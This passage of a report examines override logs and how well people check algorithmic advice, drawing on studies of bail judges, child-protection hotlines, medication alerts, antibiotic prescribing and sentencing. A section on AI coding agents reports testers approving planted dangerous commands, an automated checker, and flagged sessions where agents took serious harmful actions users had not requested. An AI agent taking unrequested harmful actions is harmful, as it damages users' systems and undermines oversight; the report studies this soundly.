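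The survey may also understate evasion, because people who evade a record usually try to hide it. One respondent had seen colleagues make "mass changes" to data to meet their performance targets, then reverse the changes once the audits were over. An auditor who examined only the current data would have found nothing wrong. To detect this, the auditor would need a history that staff could not edit, showing who made each change and when.

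None of the published results deals specifically with overrides. Respondents described many kinds of records, including customer details, error logs and financial information. A developer's reluctance to document a system may have little in common with a caseworker's reluctance to explain a decision.

The study of Avola comes closer to the subject. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers made their decisions. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff check, when they depart from Avola's advice. If only departures need a justification, this is the one-way rule that leads a caseworker in the incentive model to accept advice that is probably wrong. But the study included no caseworkers, who could have said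 whether the extra writing deters them from departing from the advice.

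## What data on overrides show about human decisions

Override logs let researchers examine people's decisions directly, whereas surveys and interviews depend on what people say about their work. The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from a log, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each override 100 recommendations. Reviewer A is right to do so in 80 cases, while Reviewer B, who picks at random, is right in only 10.

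| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Tool's errors corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Tool's errors left in place | 20 | 90 |
| New errors introduced | 20 | 90 |
| Errors at the end | 40 | 180 |

The tool alone would have made 100 errors, so A cuts the number by more than half and B nearly doubles it. When a decision has only two options, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If all errors are equally serious, a reviewer therefore improves on the tool only when more than half of their overrides are right.

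An auditor with only the log could fill in just the first row of the table. Filling in the other rows requires knowing the right answer in each case.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases that person beforehand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the "selective label" problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. The invented benefits agency has the same problem because it discovers fraud mostly in claims that caseworkers choose to investigate.

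Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score and a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 released, 8 (10%) miss a court date or get arrested again. No one can observe how many of the 20 jailed defendants would have done the same, so the total if all 100 had been released could be anywhere from 8 to 28. Applying the 10% rate to the jailed defendants gives a total of 10, but this may be too low, because the judge may have known something that the score left out, such as a threat to a witness, and jailed the most dangerous people.

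With real cases, a range of this kind can be too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated one for bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The share of judges who did worse than the city's risk algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on what they assumed about the jailed defendants, so they needed a better method.

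### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail only for people with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to jail, and 18% overall.

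Some judges are stricter than others, and a judge who jails more people leaves fewer free to offend. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. A judge can then do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by preferring to release more people than the algorithm's designers did.

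The algorithm's 80% will include some people whom the judge jailed, so the selective-outcome problem remains. To get around it, the researchers used the court's rota, which effectively randomized which judge a defendant saw on a given shift, so all the judges faced a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the outcomes of their cases approximate those of the whole low-score group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing was 13.8%. The researchers repeated this for a series of score cut-offs to get a comparison for every judge.

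An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Like Reviewer B, an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure could be off by nearly 30 points either way. Misconduct among the people released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. As a group, the judges seem to have jailed people who posed less risk than those they let go.

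The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out how better judges differed from the rest, the researchers split the 62 into two groups. The better group contained every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it was broader than the 10% who beat it. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

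The groups differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

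These results depend on what the judges were trying to achieve. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes bail an unusually good setting for such a study. The finding held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated social cost of each offence. The study's treatment of money bail is weaker, because it classed defendants who paid as released and those who did not as jailed. Whether a judge's decision counted as an override could therefore depend on whether the defendant's family raised the money.

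Even this method could not reliably measure how well any single judge performed, though the judges averaged about 610 cases each. Few caseworkers or loan officers will have a longer record. An auditor could not have relied on the judges' override rates either, because those rates had no statistically significant relationship with how well the judges performed. The rate may be more informative in other settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires.

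Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges more compliant but not noticeably more accurate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 40%, apparently because it gave judges some protection from blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Both findings fit McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that people who depart from a recommendation expect more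 blame if they turn out to be wrong.

### Child-maltreatment calls with the wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a different kind of test. The county's hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for each call, based on county records about the family. The system labelled a case "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

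De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared recalculated scores with the ones staff had seen on screen. Staff overrode the label that made an investigation mandatory in 34% of all the cases that had it and 43% of the cases that had it by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Social workers offered services to the family in more than half of the investigations of calls that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. These offers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the algorithm, though they cover only the calls that staff chose to investigate.

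Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing the fault, because they heard the call and could read the county's records, and this information would often have suggested the correct score. Even someone who ignored the displayed score might have appeared to be correcting it. But staff did not ignore the tool. Among cases that would have merited the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

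De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they had the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Seeing only a score may also have helped, since a list of the facts behind it might have discouraged them from checking. People hired after the tool arrived may do less well, but the study could not test this.

The study's benchmark is the score the algorithm should have displayed, which can itself be wrong about a child. The results therefore show that staff could often compensate for a broken calculation, but not that they can spot the mistakes of an algorithm working as designed.

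### Why the findings differ

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people override the tool more often when it is wrong. Angelova and colleagues tested whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone. A reviewer can override wrong recommendations more often than right ones and still do worse than the tool. Suppose a reviewer overrides 40% of the tool's 100 errors and 20% of its 900 correct recommendations. The reviewer is twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but 60 errors remain and the overrides add 180 new ones. The total is 240 errors, compared with 100 for the tool alone.

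Results also depend on how good the tool is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which some bail judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US risk tool, and others did not. Always following the tool would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made, with or without its help. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, the judges who saw recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of the other judges. Overriding 30% of recommendations may have been reasonable there, while 18% was too many in the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm was better than most judges.

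The information reviewers have also matters. The hotline staff had a phone call and a family's full records. The judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. They had little information that the algorithm lacked, and much of that was misleading.

**Sentencing.** An override is harder to call a mistake when the decision has several legitimate aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges often departed from its recommendations, and age, marital status, employment and race predicted when they did. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had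 always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly.

That simulation assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, an assumption the bail study was designed to avoid. Even if the assumption holds, a judge may send someone to prison as punishment or to deter others, and a forecast of reoffending measures neither aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The racial pattern is easier to establish, because an auditor can compare sentences for people with the same recommendation without knowing what anyone would have done if released. This comparison could reveal unequal treatment, but it would not show which sentences were wrong.

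From the studies they reviewed, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see little sign that judges rely too much on the tools, partly because the influence of Virginia's recommendations faded over time. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias in courts, but a judge who often overrides sound advice may still accept bad advice without checking it, and a decline in the recommendations' average influence would not show this.

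### Doctors' reasons compared with patients' charts

In medicine, unlike in bail, researchers can often judge an override by reading the patient's chart, without waiting to see what happens. They can also check the reason the doctor gave. The alerts mostly concern drugs that interact badly, doses that are too high and known allergies.

Override logs are not always complete. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in a single year, of which staff overrode 98%. When the researchers checked 65 of the overridden alerts by hand, the records agreed for 88%, and some alerts were missing from the chart. Because the sample was so small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%.

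An override rate of 98% suggests that most alerts were unhelpful, that staff had stopped reading them, or both. Chart reviews help separate these explanations. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) to be inappropriate because the drugs put the patient at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. More than half of the clinicians had inappropriately overridden at least three alerts. The most common recorded reason, given for 44% of all overrides, was "will monitor as recommended".

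A doctor's promise to monitor a patient can only be checked later, by seeing whether the doctor ordered the test. Such promises are common. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons in use at ten sites. One site offered three and another a hundred. Three categories covered 78% of all overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Doctors dispute the alert only when they choose the second. They can be more informative in their own words. In 98 free-text comments on the kidney-disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied, some doctors wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, or that they disagreed with the alert.

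Some override logs contain almost no real reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the override. They typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Although staff filled in the reason field for 62% of overrides, most of the entries would be worthless to an auditor.

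The most detailed chart review examined overrides for which doctors gave the reason "Inaccurate warning". If doctors used this reason honestly, it would point directly to faults in the software. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) looked at 26,501 overrides in the intensive care units of a US teaching hospital. Doctors gave this reason for only 268 of them (1%). Two reviewers read the charts for the 93 of these that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

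| Type of alert | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Override was appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 93 | 61 (66%) |

Doctors who chose "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding an allergy alert were usually right to override it. In 30 of the 40 appropriate cases, the patient had already taken the drug without harm. In five, the software had matched the wrong ingredient, for instance by treating an allergy to one drug as an allergy to the salt water mixed with another. For drug interactions, the same reason was wrong in all 15 cases because the warnings were accurate. Some of the doctors may have meant that the danger was small because intensive care staff watch patients closely. An auditor who took the reason literally would have switched off accurate drug interaction alerts.

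Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever gave this reason, so its rarity is not evidence that the other warnings were accurate. The reviewers judged from patients' charts whether overrides were reasonable, and did not check whether patients were harmed.

The design of an override form can affect the quality of the reasons people give. Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, randomly assigned 22 clinicians to start with either a standard list of reasons or a list tailored to the type of alert, and later switched each group to the other list. Over 1,829 alerts, the tailored list produced more reasons that fitted the alert but did not reduce nonsense answers. A reason that fits the alert can still be untrue, and the study did not test whether the clinicians prescribed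 better. Trials in child protection and antibiotic prescribing come closer to testing effects on decisions.

Hospitals can learn about their software from override logs even when the recorded reasons are poor. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to check a patient's home medications. It went off whenever a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Doctors dismissed the alert because it was badly timed, so retraining them would have been pointless. Where staff write comments, there may be too many for anyone to read. *Why do users override alerts?* tests whether a language model can summarise them.

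Newer tools may generate even less feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital pilot in which users could rate the answers of an AI assistant that worked with patient records. They rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%, and nearly half of the ratings did not include a preset reason. Of the 18 ratings with a comment, 13 were negative. The log did not record what users thought of the other 768 answers.

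### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents have created many new records of human decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. A refusal is an override because the user rejects the action the agent proposed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The same people who click through individual commands evidently do read some of what the agent proposes. A plan may also be easier to judge, and it contains more to disagree with.

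Nearly all the commands behind the 97% figure may have been harmless, so it does not show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic paid a research company to give 1,053 professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replace the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

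This is much better evidence of automation bias than the approval rate, though it probably exaggerates the problem because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The comparison with the checker covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the checker would block a safe one. Anthropic published the results to support making the automated checker the default for many customers, which it did in August 2026. Its data from real use is consistent with these results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

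Approval rates also omit actions that nobody reviewed. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. If users exempt the safest commands, the approval rate for the rest may fall even though users are no more careful than before. The automated checker further reduces the number of human decisions on record, and the commands it blocks are not human overrides.

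Users can also supervise an agent by stopping it midway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

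Many interruptions of AI agents are not a sign of oversight. When Anthropic had its Claude model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% were because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. An auditor who counted every interruption as an override would greatly overstate how often people disagreed with the agent.

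Independent data suggest that how often users object is also a poor guide to the quality of the result, as it was for the two reviewers with the same override rate. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent after 3.5% to 5.2% of prompts, and after about 46% they let it finish and then asked for a correction. These rates were similar whether users wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent, but the security of the code differed. An automated scan found 0.15 potential vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines when users and agents both wrote code, and 0.47 when the agent wrote everything.

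Researchers still know little about how users decide whether to approve an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings to argue that showing people a request does not ensure they understand it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer must check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way, and that nobody has established whether people who are careful about one are careful about the other. A log of approved actions would therefore be weak evidence that someone had reviewed the code, and a record of code review would be weak evidence that someone had checked the actions.

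### What an auditor could learn

The studies that reached firm conclusions about human decisions all combined override logs with other evidence. An auditor at the benefits agency would need to do the same.

| Question | What the auditor needs besides a complete log |
|---|---|
| Do overrides fall more heavily on one group? | Details of the claimants, such as age or ethnicity |
| Are the stated reasons true? | The case files, and a later check on any promises |
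| Do caseworkers notice when the tool is wrong? | Planted test cases, or a known fault |
| Do caseworkers improve on the tool? | Outcomes and random assignment of cases, or a second decision by someone who has not seen the recommendation |

Planted cases are probably the most practical of these. Allegheny County's test happened by accident, but the agency could create one on purpose by adding invented claims with wrong recommendations to the queue. No claimant would suffer if a caseworker accepted one. The results would apply only to the kinds of error the auditor planted, and caseworkers who knew about the test might be more careful than usual.

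Independent second decisions cost more but cover ordinary claims. Suppose the auditor has specialists who are always right decide 30 of each reviewer's overrides afresh. They should agree with Reviewer A in about 24 cases and with Reviewer B in about 3, enough to tell them apart. The auditor should also sample the recommendations that each reviewer accepted. Reviewer A missed 20 errors in 900 acceptances and Reviewer B missed 90, so a sample of 100 from each should turn up about two from A and ten from B. An agency that kept records only of overrides could not draw this second sample. In practice, specialists make mistakes too, and most reviewers differ less than these two, so the auditor would need larger samples.

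Even a clear result does not make anyone answerable. Angelova and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They did not name the city, and their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to justify disciplining anyone. Readers may ask why the people who run the court let judges override a tool that predicts better than most of them do, but the research does not oblige those people to answer.

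The intensive care units had more specific information but did little with it. Doctors marked an allergy alert as inaccurate in 48 cases, and reviewers judged 40 of those overrides appropriate. Staff corrected the patient's allergy record during the stay in one case. As of 2018, the hospital was not yet routinely using these override reasons to adjust its alerts, according to *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*.

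## Experiments: does having to give a reason change decisions?

An override log records what people decided, but not what they would have decided if nobody had kept a log. To find that out, researchers have to change the rules for some people and compare their decisions with other people's. The incentive model predicts that reviewers who must explain only their overrides will make fewer of them. This improves decisions if most of the lost overrides would have been mistakes, and otherwise makes them worse. Several experiments and one change in the law test parts of this prediction.

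### Justifying an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis, although guidelines advise against it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tried three ways of discouraging this. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to use none, one, two or all three for 18 months:

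- **Suggested alternatives:** when a doctor began to order an antibiotic, the software offered other treatments.
- **Written justification:** the software asked the doctor to type a reason for the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would state "no justification given". A doctor who cancelled the order did not have to explain anything.
- **Peer comparison:** doctors received regular emails telling them whether they were among the practices' "top performers", meaning those with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions.

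With written justification, the share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. In the control group, where doctors had received only some education about the guidelines, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. The prompt therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 percentage points. A hospital that introduced it everywhere and compared the rates before and after would have estimated an effect more than twice as large as the actual one. Peer comparison also had a clear effect, but suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

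The researchers then ended all the interventions and measured prescribing again 12 months later. Infection Control Today, a trade publication, reports the rates from this follow-up, though its starting estimates differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Measure | Rate when it ended | Rate a year later | Gap to control when it ended | Gap to control a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
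| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

The gaps are rough because the groups did not start from identical rates, but four-fifths of the gap for written justification had gone within a year. In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that peer comparison lasted longer because doctors had made careful prescribing part of their "professional self-image", whereas the justifications depended on the prompt. If so, doctors who had to give reasons mostly responded to the prompt while it was there, without coming to think differently about antibiotics.

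This trial is probably the best available test of Floridi's claim that the mere possibility of being watched changes behaviour. Nobody was assigned to read the justifications, but a colleague who opened the patient's record might see one. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the effect came from that exposure and how much from the nuisance of typing. Separating the two would have required another group who typed reasons that the software discarded.

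The prompt followed a fixed rule based on the diagnosis. For these illnesses the rule was nearly always right, so it was safe to discourage departures from it by requiring reasons only for departures. An AI tool that scores benefit claims makes more mistakes, and caseworkers may have information that the tool lacks. Requiring reasons only for overrides would therefore also deter many that correct the tool's mistakes.

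The trial also measured prescriptions, so its results do not depend on the quality of the typed reasons. However, doctors could have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, much as a caseworker could avoid a reason field by reclassifying a claim.

The success of peer comparison suggests that an agency could also use its override log to send caseworkers regular feedback on their own decisions. The emails worked because the guidelines supplied a standard of good prescribing. An agency that ranked its caseworkers by override rate would have no such standard, and would push them towards the average. It could instead rank them by how many planted errors they caught.

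### Answering for accuracy

Antibiotic prompts discourage people from departing from good advice. Reviewers of AI systems are also supposed to notice bad advice. In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to study whether accountability helps people do this.

Researchers first had to measure how often people follow bad advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the gauges.

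On average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't.

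Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then tested whether students would do better if they expected to justify their performance afterwards. The effect depended on what they had to justify. Automation bias fell when students were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In both cases, a student who wrongly followed the aid had as much to explain as one who wrongly ignored it, which matches the equal-blame rule in the incentive model. A log in which caseworkers must give reasons only when they override the tool creates a different kind of accountability, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

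Accountability may help most when the tool is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

Results with professionals have been less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with trained pilots in airline-type cockpits, and making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable behaved differently from the rest, but the researchers found this only when they reanalyzed the data. Careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable, in which case a new reporting duty would not make other pilots careful.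 Experienced pilots may also have felt accountable already, which would leave little for the experiment to add.

Expecting an interview can change how people behave even when no supervisor is in the room. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but not significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins found only two earlier published studies of accountability in work with automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effects last. An hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a caseworker will behave after years of filling in the same reason field, and the antibiotic results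 suggest that effects can fade quickly once the pressure stops.

Wilkins also cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. Override logs usually meet the first condition, since caseworkers see the reason field every day, but often not the second. For example, a caseworker whose manager regularly praises the tool knows that agreeing with it will cause less trouble. The agency could partly correct this by having someone with no stake in the tool read a sample of cases, including those where the caseworker agreed with it.

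Telling people that they are responsible for a decision is a weaker measure than making them explain it. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information, some were also told that the system could make errors, and others were also told that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check the AI's advice more thoroughly, and those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The reminder of responsibility did not increase checking, which surprised the researchers. The experiment suggests that putting "the caseworker remains responsible for every decision" in a manual may have little effect beyond establishing who is to blame for mistakes.

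### Judges who had to report their leniency

All these studies were short or involved people with little at stake. In 2003 the US Congress put much heavier pressure on federal judges, whose sentences follow guidelines that set a range for each combination of offence and criminal record. A sentence below the range was a "downward departure". Such a departure closely resembles an override, although the guidelines are a rule book and don't involve AI.

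The Feeney Amendment, part of the PROTECT Act of 2003, restricted these departures. Appeal courts, which had previously deferred to the trial judge's reasons, now had to consider them afresh. Congress also demanded reports on departures. Las Vegas Sun's *Tough on justice* (2004), an editorial hostile to the law, describes a list of lenient judges that the Justice Department compiled and sent to the judiciary committees of Congress. The record of departures thus had readers who were interested in it and could bring about consequences for the judges, which most override logs lack.

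Freeborn and Hartmann (2009), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, analysed all federal sentences from 1999 to 2004, allowing for differences in offence, district, criminal history and demographics. They estimate that the amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5% and lengthened prison sentences by two months. They found no evidence that judges adjusted sentences to get round it.

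Judges therefore responded, though only modestly given how much pressure they faced. It is harder to tell how much of the response came from the reporting. The law also tightened appeals and, as the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* explains, at least temporarily banned downward departures in sex offence cases, so some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. The Justice Department was also changing its own policies. Because the law applied to federal judges nationwide, there was no similar group of unaffected judges to compare them with.

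The results also do not show that sentences got better. Longer sentences are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too short, and the study did not test whether they were, for example by following offenders after release. Nor is it clear that sentences became more uniform in a useful sense. Fewer departures bring sentences closer to the guidelines, but two people in the same guideline range may deserve different treatment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2003 Report to the Congress* defended departures for this reason, as a way to handle unusual cases and a source of feedback for the commission, which writes the guidelines. Bank supervisors later took the same view of overrides, as possible evidence that a model needs revision. A rule that suppresses departures therefore leaves the commission with less evidence for revising the guidelines.

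Congress had asked only for fewer departures, not for better ones. Allenbaugh (2003), in *The PROTECT Act's Sentencing Provisions, And the Attorney General's Controversial Memo*, quotes its instruction to the commission to ensure that departures "are substantially reduced". The raw count was a poor basis for this target because, as the commission found, prosecutors had initiated a significant share of the departures. The supposed trend towards leniency was also doubtful. Schanzenbach (2005), in *Have Federal Judges Changed Their Sentencing Practices?*, examined all federal sentences from 1993 to 2001 and argues that practices had not changed appreciably. Changes in the kinds of offences and offenders, and in where the courts sentenced them, could explain much of the recorded increase in departures. An agency that limits overrides because the rate has risen could make the same mistake if its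 caseworkers have simply been getting harder claims.

The pressure was also one-sided, because judges were not listed for being too harsh. Under the incentive model, people should then move in the direction that carries no extra blame, and sentences did get longer. Bibas, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, predicted that the amendment would shift power from judges to prosecutors, who could still grant leniency through plea bargains. Freeborn and Hartmann's finding about judges does not settle whether he was right. A similar shift could happen in any organisation that logs only the final decision. If caseworkers must justify their overrides but a team leader can quietly remove a claim from the queue, some discretion may move to the team leader, whose decisions leave no override on record.

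### Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's

An organisation can ask reviewers to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's advice, instead of asking them to explain their decision afterwards. Green suggests testing this, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) did so in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. For each meal pictured, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

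Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They chose for themselves before seeing the suggestion and could then change their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| What participants saw | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
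|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs that made them think first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first did more than three times as well as those who saw the suggestion immediately, but still much worse than people with no AI. Results across all meals hardly differed, because the think-first groups seem to have benefited less from the AI when it was right. Judging by the averages, they found the ingredient in roughly 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. In this experiment, the designs made people less dependent on the AI without improving their overall results. They would be more useful where following a wrong recommendation does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

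The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so there is no evidence that writing down an initial answer works better than a 30-second delay. But the written answer also leaves a record that auditors can use. Suppose a caseworker enters "do not investigate", sees the tool recommend "investigate", and then opens an investigation. An ordinary override log would show only that the caseworker accepted the recommendation. A log with the initial answer would also show that the tool changed the caseworker's mind. Auditors could find such cases and check whether the changes were for the better. They could also tell which caseworkers agreed with the tool from the start and which merely gave in to it.

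Staff may dislike the arrangement. Participants who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chose its design from a staff satisfaction survey could easily pick the one that encouraged the most automation bias. The thinking designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who do not. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus and had about 15 minutes of work to do, with no queue of claims waiting. In a busy office, people who do not enjoy mental effort might enter any initial answer just to reach the recommendation.

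### Child-protection teams with and without a tool

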